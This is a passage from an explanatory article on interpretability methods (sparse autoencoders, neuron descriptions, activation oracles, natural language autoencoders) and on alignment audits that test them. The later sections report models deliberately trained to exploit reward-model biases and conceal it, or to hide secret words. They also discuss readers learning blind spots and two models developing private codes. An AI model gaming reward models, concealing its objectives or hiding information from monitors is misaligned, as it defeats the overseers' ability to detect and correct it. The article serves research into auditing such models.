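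When the researchers made all the features equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them and the others almost none, so the choice of SAE matters a lot. Concepts in a real model may also be easier to find than these features, which pointed in random directions and were unrelated to one another. But with the realistic mix of common and rare features, almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common ones. If real SAEs do the same, a dangerous concept that a model rarely uses would be among the last they recover.

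### Errors in the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which came from the top 0.6% of neurons. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text that did make the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the description.

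Neurons fired on 64% of the sentences where their descriptions implied that they should, and the descriptions fit only 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. One neuron's description was about four-digit years, but the neuron fired on "1959" and not on "2003", and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

Huang and colleagues show how the usual scoring can miss such errors. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but be described as "year 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The five excerpts with the strongest activations will all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. Choi and colleagues test on more excerpts, but only five of them are random, so their scores could miss the same kind of error.

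Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the effects their descriptions suggest. If a set of neurons represents years, patching its values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". They ran tests like this with numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, patching increasingly large groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their descriptions changed the answer no more often than neurons chosen at random. The exception was number neurons, which did somewhat better.

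Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept had far more effect, so the descriptions had failed to identify the right neurons. But the researchers found no task where patching a single neuron was enough to change the answer. Even a perfect description of one neuron might therefore explain very little of what the model does.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL include the phrase "related to". For instance, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in something more precise, such as a programming language, though fewer people could read them.

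### High scores for random models

An accurate description may still reveal nothing about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models (open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, which leaves a model unable to predict text. They trained SAEs on both the original and the random models, had Llama 3.1 70B describe a sample of features from each, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

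The scores were often similar, particularly in the larger models, but the gap was wider in small ones. This may be why Sam Marks and his collaborators, who had randomized a small model, saw little pattern in its features.

The researchers traced much of this to features that respond to a single word. Even a model with random weights starts from the same numbers each time a given token appears, so an SAE can learn to recognize that token. One feature in a random model fired on "tasks" and another on "small". Such features are easy to describe but don't reflect anything the model learned. When the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, the descriptions scored close to chance.

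In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these were still easy to describe. The random models had almost no features like these. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well find meaningful features in trained models. They object to the average score because it doesn't show whether an SAE has found any.

In a related test, Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE but left the model alone. In one version, each feature had to stay close to a direction chosen at random before training. On Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of these SAEs' features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The partly random SAEs also worked just as well for making targeted changes to the model (0.73 against 0.72). Training could still adjust the features somewhat, since they needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with their random directions. Still,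 if an SAE with largely arbitrary features can score this well, such scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

### Replacing a layer with its descriptions

If descriptions capture what a layer's features do, we should be able to run the model on the descriptions alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this on one neuron layer of Pythia 160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder to stand in for the layer, with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. They then had a language model describe each feature in one sentence.

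They then removed the part of the transcoder that calculates how strongly each feature fires. Llama 3 8B predicted this instead, using only the feature's description and the text so far. It had to make a separate prediction for every feature, which came to about 327 million for 10,000 prompts. The rest of the transcoder converted the predictions into an output, and the rest of Pythia ran as usual.

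With the transcoder's real activations, Pythia predicted text about as well as an earlier version that had seen 25% of the training data. With activations predicted from the descriptions, it did about as well as a version that had seen only 10 to 15%, and setting the layer's output to zero gave a similar result. Measured by loss recovered, the descriptions therefore explained almost none of the layer's contribution. The researchers repeated the experiment with an SAE and got similar results.

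Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to false alarms. When a feature was inactive, Llama correctly predicted this about 80% of the time. But more than 32,700 features are inactive at any token, so a 20% error rate means about 6,500 false alarms, compared with 32 features that should be active. Even 99% accuracy would give over 300 false alarms. With Llama's unadjusted predictions, Pythia did about as badly as a model that had barely begun training. Adjusting the predictions so that each feature would fire about as often as it really does removed most of the false alarms, but also many correct predictions.

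This also explains how descriptions can do well on detection and fail here. Detection uses equal numbers of excerpts that do and don't activate a feature. In ordinary text, a feature from this transcoder is inactive about 1,000 times for every time it is active, so a useful description has to exclude nearly all text.

The experiment used a small, old model to make the predictions, and Paulo and Belrose expected that more data for the adjustment would have helped. When they based the adjustment on the true distribution of activations, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero. A stronger model with longer descriptions would presumably do better still. But it would need to be right about inactive features 99.9% of the time to produce no more false alarms than there are active features.

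### Descriptions from outputs, weights and context

Some features may get poor descriptions because the describing model is given only the text that activates them. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI describes a feature in a Pythia model that activates on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks. Llama could not identify a pattern in these. When also given the tokens the feature makes more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself", Llama correctly described the feature as promoting female pronouns.

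Paulo and colleagues developed a test for descriptions of this kind. They increase a feature's activation while the model writes, then measure how much more plausible the description becomes to another language model that reads the text. SAE features did better on this test than random directions. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better than those with high ones, which suggests that some apparently meaningless features have a clear effect on the output. In very capable models, a feature's effect may also be easier to describe than what activates it, since working out what activates it could mean retracing a long computation.

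Researchers can also use a model's weights to describe its features. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, which describes transcoder features without an explainer model or a large collection of text. WeightLens calculates from the weights which tokens should activate a feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. It then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that do activate the feature.

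WeightLens produced descriptions for 59% of the features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest mostly depend on context. Text written to fit these descriptions activated the features at least as reliably as text written from ordinary descriptions. But the features also fired more often on text that didn't fit the descriptions, probably because the descriptions are lists of tokens, which leave out the context. Ordinary methods also tended to do badly on the features that WeightLens couldn't describe.

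Golimblevskaia and colleagues built CircuitLens to describe features that depend on context. It traces which earlier words contributed to a feature's activation through the attention heads, and hides the other words from the describing model. It also identifies which of the language model's next words the feature contributed to. If different circuits activate the feature on different texts, CircuitLens groups the texts by circuit, has the describing model explain each group, and merges the explanations.

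CircuitLens showed that one feature in Gemma 2 2B mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". The feature fires on "on" and certain verbs, which alone would suggest a label about prepositions or verbs. With 24 million tokens of text, CircuitLens's descriptions were competitive with ordinary ones drawn from 2.3 billion, though tracing a feature's effects on output takes a lot of compute.

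Both methods, like the ordinary ones, scored low on predicting what a feature does to the model's output, and scores improved only in later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the scores are low because models are redundant, so changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect. They suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits instead, which would bring automated description closer to circuit analysis.

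### Agents that run follow-up experiments

All these methods produce a description from evidence collected in advance. A researcher would test the first guess by trying a case that might prove it wrong. Bills and colleagues found that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the results. An agent could do this repeatedly. For the neuron labeled "year 2000 and 2001", it could try "2001" and see that the neuron doesn't fire.

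Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that does this for models that process images. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann was one of its two lead researchers. Given a question, such as what a neuron responds to, MAIA can generate an image, edit it, check how strongly the neuron fires, and use the result to plan its next experiment. The researchers tested it on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people.

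There is no equally strong result for language models yet. HyVE, Khan and colleagues' agent for explaining circuits, works in a similar way, but its descriptions were often only partly correct. Running several experiments on each of a million features would also take far more compute than writing a million descriptions. As a compromise, EleutherAI proposes describing every feature with methods that need less compute and having agents investigate only the features on which those methods disagree. This could correct many wrong labels, but it wouldn't help with the London boroughs that have no feature to label.

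## Can a language model read out what an activation contains?

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models to take in another model's whole activation and describe it in words or answer questions about it, as an alternative to labeling neurons and features one by one. These activation readers aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so they can report anything they have learned to put into words, but they can also report things the activation doesn't contain.

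### Asking questions about an activation

If the reader is a copy of the *target* (the model under study), the two models' activations have the same length. A researcher can therefore put a placeholder token in the reader's prompt, insert the target's activation there, and ask about it in ordinary language.

Even an untrained copy can sometimes describe an activation, but training helps a lot. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the task in 2024 and called it *LatentQA*. They instructed the target to behave a certain way in conversations, such as acting like a pirate, and trained a reader to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the target's activations. They could grade the answers because they knew the instructions.

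Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of questions. An *activation oracle*, as they call such a reader, gets a prompt like "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one activation inserted at each of the first three question marks. The insertion happens after the oracle's second layer. Write *h* for the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and *v* for the target's activation:

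new activation = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing *v* by its length ‖*v*‖ keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖*h*‖ makes it as long as *h*. Activations from different layers can have very different lengths, so this puts them all on a scale the oracle can handle.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
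| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | Answer the LatentQA questions |
| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | Say, for instance, whether a statement is true or a review is positive |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Predict the words just before or after the activations |

The nearby-text task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took 10 hours on one GPU.

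Karvonen and colleagues compared training mixtures on 12 combinations of target model and test, and the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of them. Both the variety and the quantity of training data seem to matter. Adding the nearby-text task improved most results when the total was fixed at 400,000 examples, and using all one million examples improved them further. But the oracles were often wrong, and they usually answered even when they had little information, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

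### Is the reader only recovering the text?

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. A language model reading the activation could work out what the text said and then answer from its own knowledge, so its answer might be correct without revealing anything about the target model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information *privileged* if a researcher can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They began with factual questions that earlier studies had used to test readers, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama given the text and the question but no activations. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text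 from the activations. On most types of question, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the reader's. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a reader's answers reveal anything about the target.

In the next experiment, the target was trained on facts about invented people, such as their country and favorite food. The target then read a text that gave only a person's name, and the reader had to supply the facts from the target's activations. The table averages the reader's accuracy over six types of fact.

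| What the target had learned | What the reader had learned | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit stereotypes about each name | Nothing about these people | 33% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | Nothing about these people | 4% |
| Made-up facts about people with made-up names | Nothing about these people | 0% |
| Made-up facts about people with made-up names | The same kind of made-up facts | 24% |
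| Nothing about these people | The same kind of made-up facts | 27% |

The reader seems to have guessed from the names. After the researchers shuffled the facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had actually learned. The last result is the most damaging, since the target knew nothing about these people and a faithful reader would have had nothing to report. (Each type of fact had at most 10 possible answers in the last two tests, so some correct answers were luck.)

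Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, using shuffled facts. They trained each oracle only on the original model and then applied it to a copy that had learned the shuffled facts, so the answers were in neither the text nor the oracle's training. Untrained readers for the open models got about 5% right, and oracles with the full training mixture got about 14%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

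The scores may be low partly because the targets hadn't learned the facts very securely. The targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The oracles recovered some information that only the target had learned, which Li and colleagues' reader had failed to do. But the oracles were wrong about two-thirds of the time or more, so their answer to any particular question can't be trusted.

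### Answers that can be traced to a list of concepts

Nobody can see which part of an activation led an oracle to its answer. Transluce's researchers tried to fix this with the *predictive concept decoder*, which Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, applied to Llama 3.1 8B. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder takes the activation at one layer and calculates how strongly each of 32,768 learned concepts is present.
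2. It keeps the 16 strongest concepts at each token and sets the others to zero.
3. A decoder, which is a lightly retrained copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and a question, and writes an answer.

The encoder is simple. If *a* is the activation, the decoder receives

*a*′ = *W*₂ × top16(*W*₁*a* + *b*)

where *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* are numbers learned in training. Each concept is a direction in the activations, much like an SAE feature. The encoder doesn't see the question, so it has to pick concepts that would help with many questions. Huang and colleagues then used the procedure for describing neurons to describe every concept, so that a person can check what the decoder had to work with.

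Most of the training used ordinary web text. The researchers split each passage into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama read the first two stretches, the encoder picked out concepts from the second, and the decoder used them to predict the third. This trained the encoder and decoder together. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about a user, such as the user's job or marital status.

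The decoder's predictions kept improving as training grew from 18 million to 144 million tokens. The concepts also became easier to describe, but this leveled off at around 100 million tokens, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. But concepts tended to stop activating. In a run with 72 million tokens, nearly a third stopped before the researchers changed the training to revive them. After 36 million tokens, the decoder matched a LatentQA reader on questions about users' gender and age, even though the decoder hadn't trained on these questions and the LatentQA reader received the full activations.

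On harder tasks, 16 concepts may be too few. In one test, Llama was about to answer a harmful request because of a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse. The decoder recognized this more than three times as often when it was given the full activations instead of 16 concepts.

The concept list is most convincing when other evidence supports it. For example, Llama sometimes outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what else Llama was considering, its answers mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, so the date explanation is probably right.

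In a weaker example, the decoder often attributed Llama's refusals of harmful requests to legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, a highly active concept had a description that mentioned legal contexts, but the same description also mentioned periods. A concept that fires on periods could be active on almost any prompt, so its activity is weak evidence of why Llama refused.

### Natural language autoencoders

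Oracles and concept decoders answer questions, so someone has to know what to ask. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger had proposed something similar in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

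An NLA consists of two language models, both built from copies of the target. The *verbalizer* takes an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* gets only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the average reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *V*(*h*) is the verbalizer's description, and *R* turns the description back into an activation. An NLA must pass the information through a few paragraphs of text, whereas an SAE passes it through a short list of feature strengths.

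The verbalizer needs initial training because an ordinary copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, which it has never encountered before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write what a language model would probably be attending to there. One text about Korean history broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name of the dynasty needed completing and that an account of a cabinet meeting was about to follow. The verbalizer learned to write such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. This warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. But the summaries are Claude's guesses based on the text, and the researchers acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

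The next stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. Suppose one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4 (invented numbers). Training then makes descriptions like the first more likely. It also reduces the reconstructor's error on the verbalizer's descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its original way of writing.

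FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs Anthropic tested on three Claude models. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on 16 GPUs.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the target uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. In about half the attempts, Claude switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd.

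Adding the word "mouse" might simply have made Claude more likely to write it, so another experiment is more informative. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but Claude's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and altered the activation accordingly. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention them. Both experiments show that an NLA can capture information that affects what the model does, but not that everything else in the description is true.

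### Good reconstruction doesn't require true statements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a false description can contain enough.

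Suppose a verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, whether or not the text names him. During training, the reconstructor learns to treat "Jungjong" as meaning Joseon history in general. It then reconstructs the activation well, so training does not penalize the false claim. Correcting the claim could even make the reconstruction worse until the reconstructor adapted.

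*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, simple linear classifiers identified the categories of those activations better than the verbalizer did.

A verbalizer can also score well by quoting the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that had read the activations of 12 tokens. FVE isn't strictly comparable between models, but this suggests that a large part of Anthropic's 0.6 to 0.8 could come from information about the most recent words. Anthropic's descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they can't quote all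 of it because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

FVE also doesn't give more weight to the information people care about most. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several abilities over 500 training steps, and all improved during the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at describing how Qwen had solved a math problem and at revealing when a book was written. The researchers suspect that the verbalizer was replacing useful information with details that reduced the error more.

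The two models might develop a private code, in which particular wordings carry information that a human reader can't see. In early Anthropic runs without a warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text while FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. If the models relied on a code in the exact wording, these changes should have lowered FVE sharply, but it fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Making the descriptions coherent or cutting them to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but those changes also removed information. Hidden codes therefore don't seem to be a serious problem yet, although the quality of the writing declined throughout training.

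### Confabulation

Many false claims in these descriptions sound plausible. Researchers call this *confabulation*. Bazzani and Mossing's basic NLA described a notice about a Korean-language event where the prize was a Cornell gift card. The description correctly identified a Korean program at an American university, but named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago instead of Cornell.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. They had a smaller Claude model split each description into separate claims and check them against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, such as quotations. False claims were common, and more training didn't make them rarer, but most were related to the text. For example, one description wrongly said that a passage on Korean historical records mentioned a particular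 set of royal annals.

Anthropic's researchers had the NLA describe each of the last 10 tokens of a text and found that claims appearing in several descriptions were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and put little weight on details that appear only once. But neighboring activations come from nearly the same text, so a verbalizer can also repeat a wrong guess.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise assesses each claim separately instead of giving the whole description one score.

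These accuracy checks cover only claims about the text, because researchers can check those against the text itself. They can't do this for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, and such claims are the main reason to use an NLA. The error rate for claims about the model's thinking could be higher or lower than for claims about the text.

Oracles have the added problem that a question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewording could raise or lower scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They find such errors harder to spot than an NLA's, because an oracle can produce a plausible story based on the question.

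An oracle can answer wrongly even when its scores for the possible answers contain useful information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles for Qwen3-8B often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But when a sycophantic case and an ordinary one were picked at random, the oracle's score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

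### Blind spots

One might expect an oracle to read a suspicious model better after training on that model's own activations. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can have the opposite effect. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", but never says it. They then asked three kinds of oracle to name the word:

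| What the oracle trained on | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for copies trained only on the game. Copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word were harder for all the oracles to read, and the differences were smaller for those copies.

The oracles still contained the information, since a linear classifier could identify the secret word from an oracle's internal activations. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers also made the right answer more likely again. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon" when tested on a copy with both secret words. The oracle probably learned to ignore its copy's secret word because the word was present in the activations throughout training but never helped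 to answer a training question. If so, an oracle trained on a model with a constant hidden goal might learn to ignore that goal too.

A safer option may be to train the reader on the original model and then apply it to the altered copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with NLAs for four models and 12 altered copies, each with a secret word. The NLAs named the word at 14 to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had an NLA describe the difference between the altered and original models' activations. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested, and further training on such differences improved the results. Both methods require the original model, which outside auditors may not have.

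### What it costs to read a transcript

A standard NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, taken from one layer and one token position. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts much longer than that, and many real transcripts are longer. They also rule out running NLAs on every token during a model's training. SAEs and linear classifiers might scale that far, because they need only simple calculations on each activation.

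To see whether Claude suspected that it was being tested, the Anthropic team read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript. In one set of tests, these descriptions showed fewer signs of suspicion than Claude's written responses did. The remarks expressing suspicion took up only a small part of a long response, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to them didn't mention the suspicion.

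The choice of layer matters too. For six secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's basic NLA did better with activations from an early layer than with those from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. A concept missing from a description may therefore be present elsewhere in the model.

NLAs come close to Greenblatt's idea of writing each part of a model's manual only when someone asks for it. A researcher can request a description of any activation at the chosen layer, but the description covers only that activation's contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't yet show how a model combines information across layers or what algorithm it uses, which is what a circuit is supposed to explain.

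### Better oracles

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues improved oracles mainly by writing better training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the target's activations on that part might answer it, which discourages an oracle from merely recovering the text. On their new benchmark, where guessing scores 0, replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310.

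Three other changes brought the score to 0.435. The oracle received activations from five neighboring layers instead of one, these activations were inserted more strongly, and the oracle trained on text the target had written. Its answers also became less vague. The new questions at first led to more false claims because the oracle's claims were more specific, but the later changes reduced the false claims. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in ability marginal but the gains in ease of use substantial.

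Their oracles also did better when given more activations. When asked why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen's own when it was given the full text and asked directly.

Asking the same question several times can filter out false answers. In a test with secret words, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but they discarded about four-fifths of the cases. This could help an investigator who wants a few reliable leads, but it wouldn't help show that a model has no secret.

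On narrow tasks, oracles could match linear classifiers with special training but never significantly beat them. The researchers also briefly tried a reader that received the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as well. They don't treat this informal result as strong evidence, but this comparison is needed to test Li and colleagues' criticism.

### Newer readers

By November 2026, some readers could take activations from most or all of a model's layers at once. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B. Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA receives activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, along with a weighted summary of the activations at earlier tokens. The improved NLA beat the basic one on most of their tests.

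They also tried to reduce confabulation by having Claude reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vaguer. For the Korean-language notice, it no longer named the wrong universities and wrote only that the event was probably at a university. Applying the reward during only the last 50 training steps made claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

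To save compute, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of up to 256 tokens and had the NLA describe the average. This works for information that is present throughout a passage. When Qwen invented a record that it had failed to find, averaging over more tokens made the invention easier to detect, until the window became longer than the invented passage. But averaging dilutes information that appears only briefly, such as the secret word in the guessing game, which shows up mainly at the start of a response.

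In their most interesting experiment, they gave Qwen blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. Qwen did better under almost all of 32 ways of asking when given NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. Its activations therefore seem to contain conclusions that it can't state when asked.

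A larger model may not need this help, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The verbalizer may also have drawn some of the conclusions itself, because it learned to write from another Claude model's summaries. Even so, an ordinary copy of the target given the full text did worse here, whereas in Li and colleagues' first test such a copy did as well as the reader.

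The NLAs were less successful at explaining why Qwen gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question as if it were correct, then used the NLA to judge whether this hint had caused Qwen's mistake. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor any of their improvements made the NLA better at this. They cite another 2026 study, also led by Karvonen, in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior, possibly because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

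## Which methods find hidden problems in audited models?

An audit tests whether a method can find what is wrong with a model, which a high description score doesn't show. Researchers train a model to have a particular fault, then see whether investigators who don't know about the fault can find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often each tool leads investigators to it and compare that with how often they find it by just talking to the model. Investigators can miss the fault even when a method's explanations are accurate, because a circuit may explain a different behavior, or they may overlook the relevant label among a million others.

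### A model trained to please its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known audit. It involves *reward models*, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human raters. Reward models can have biases, and a language model that learned about these biases could exploit them to get higher scores.

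Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic turned Claude Haiku 3.5 into a model with a hidden problem. The training text included documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. These range from harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

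An investigator who talks to this model may notice that it puts chocolate in unlikely recipes. To succeed, the investigator has to find the common cause of all its odd behaviors, which is that it does whatever it predicts reward models will score highly. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams did this.

Unlike people, an AI agent can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to its success. Agents given a sparse autoencoder (SAE) succeeded only if the SAE's training text included the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente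 and colleagues worry that such an SAE is mainly a complicated way to search that text.

### The 2026 comparison

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on general text, without the fake documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the 2025 audit. They varied which tools it could use and how much of the target's training data it could search.

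Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports. A report had to establish that the target had learned of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviors. It could do this by, for instance, naming the Oxford study or citing internal evidence that the target represented its own behavior as an example of these biases. The researchers had added internal evidence as an option to an older rubric, then adjusted the rubric until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports. Accepting internal evidence seems fair, but it mostly benefits tools that read activations.

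Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, gives the success rates for agents that had no training data.

| Training data the agent could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12 to 15% success with an NLA, under 3% without one |
| Only the early training text, which contained the fake documents | Search alone did well, and NLAs didn't help |
| All of it | NLAs raised the success rate, but SAEs didn't |

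Agents did better with only the early text than with all the data. They seemed to assume that misbehavior comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched data from those stages. With only the early text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost immediately.

In a typical success with an NLA, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the activations across the response. Some described the behavior as an instance of known reward-model biases, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general, much like the SAE that lacked features for many London boroughs. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a quirk to its cause and didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks agents found.

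These agents still succeeded in only 13% of audits. At that rate, an auditor would need about 17 independent runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, and would then have to recognize the right report among the wrong ones.

The result also relied on earlier, more detailed research. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer mentioned some of the model's specific biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

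The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so it had already been trained on the fake documents. Auditors would start from a copy of a real model too, and the researchers believe that NLA training brought out what the target had learned. But the verbalizer might have supplied part of the explanation from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation.

### Secret words, jailbreaks and hidden hints

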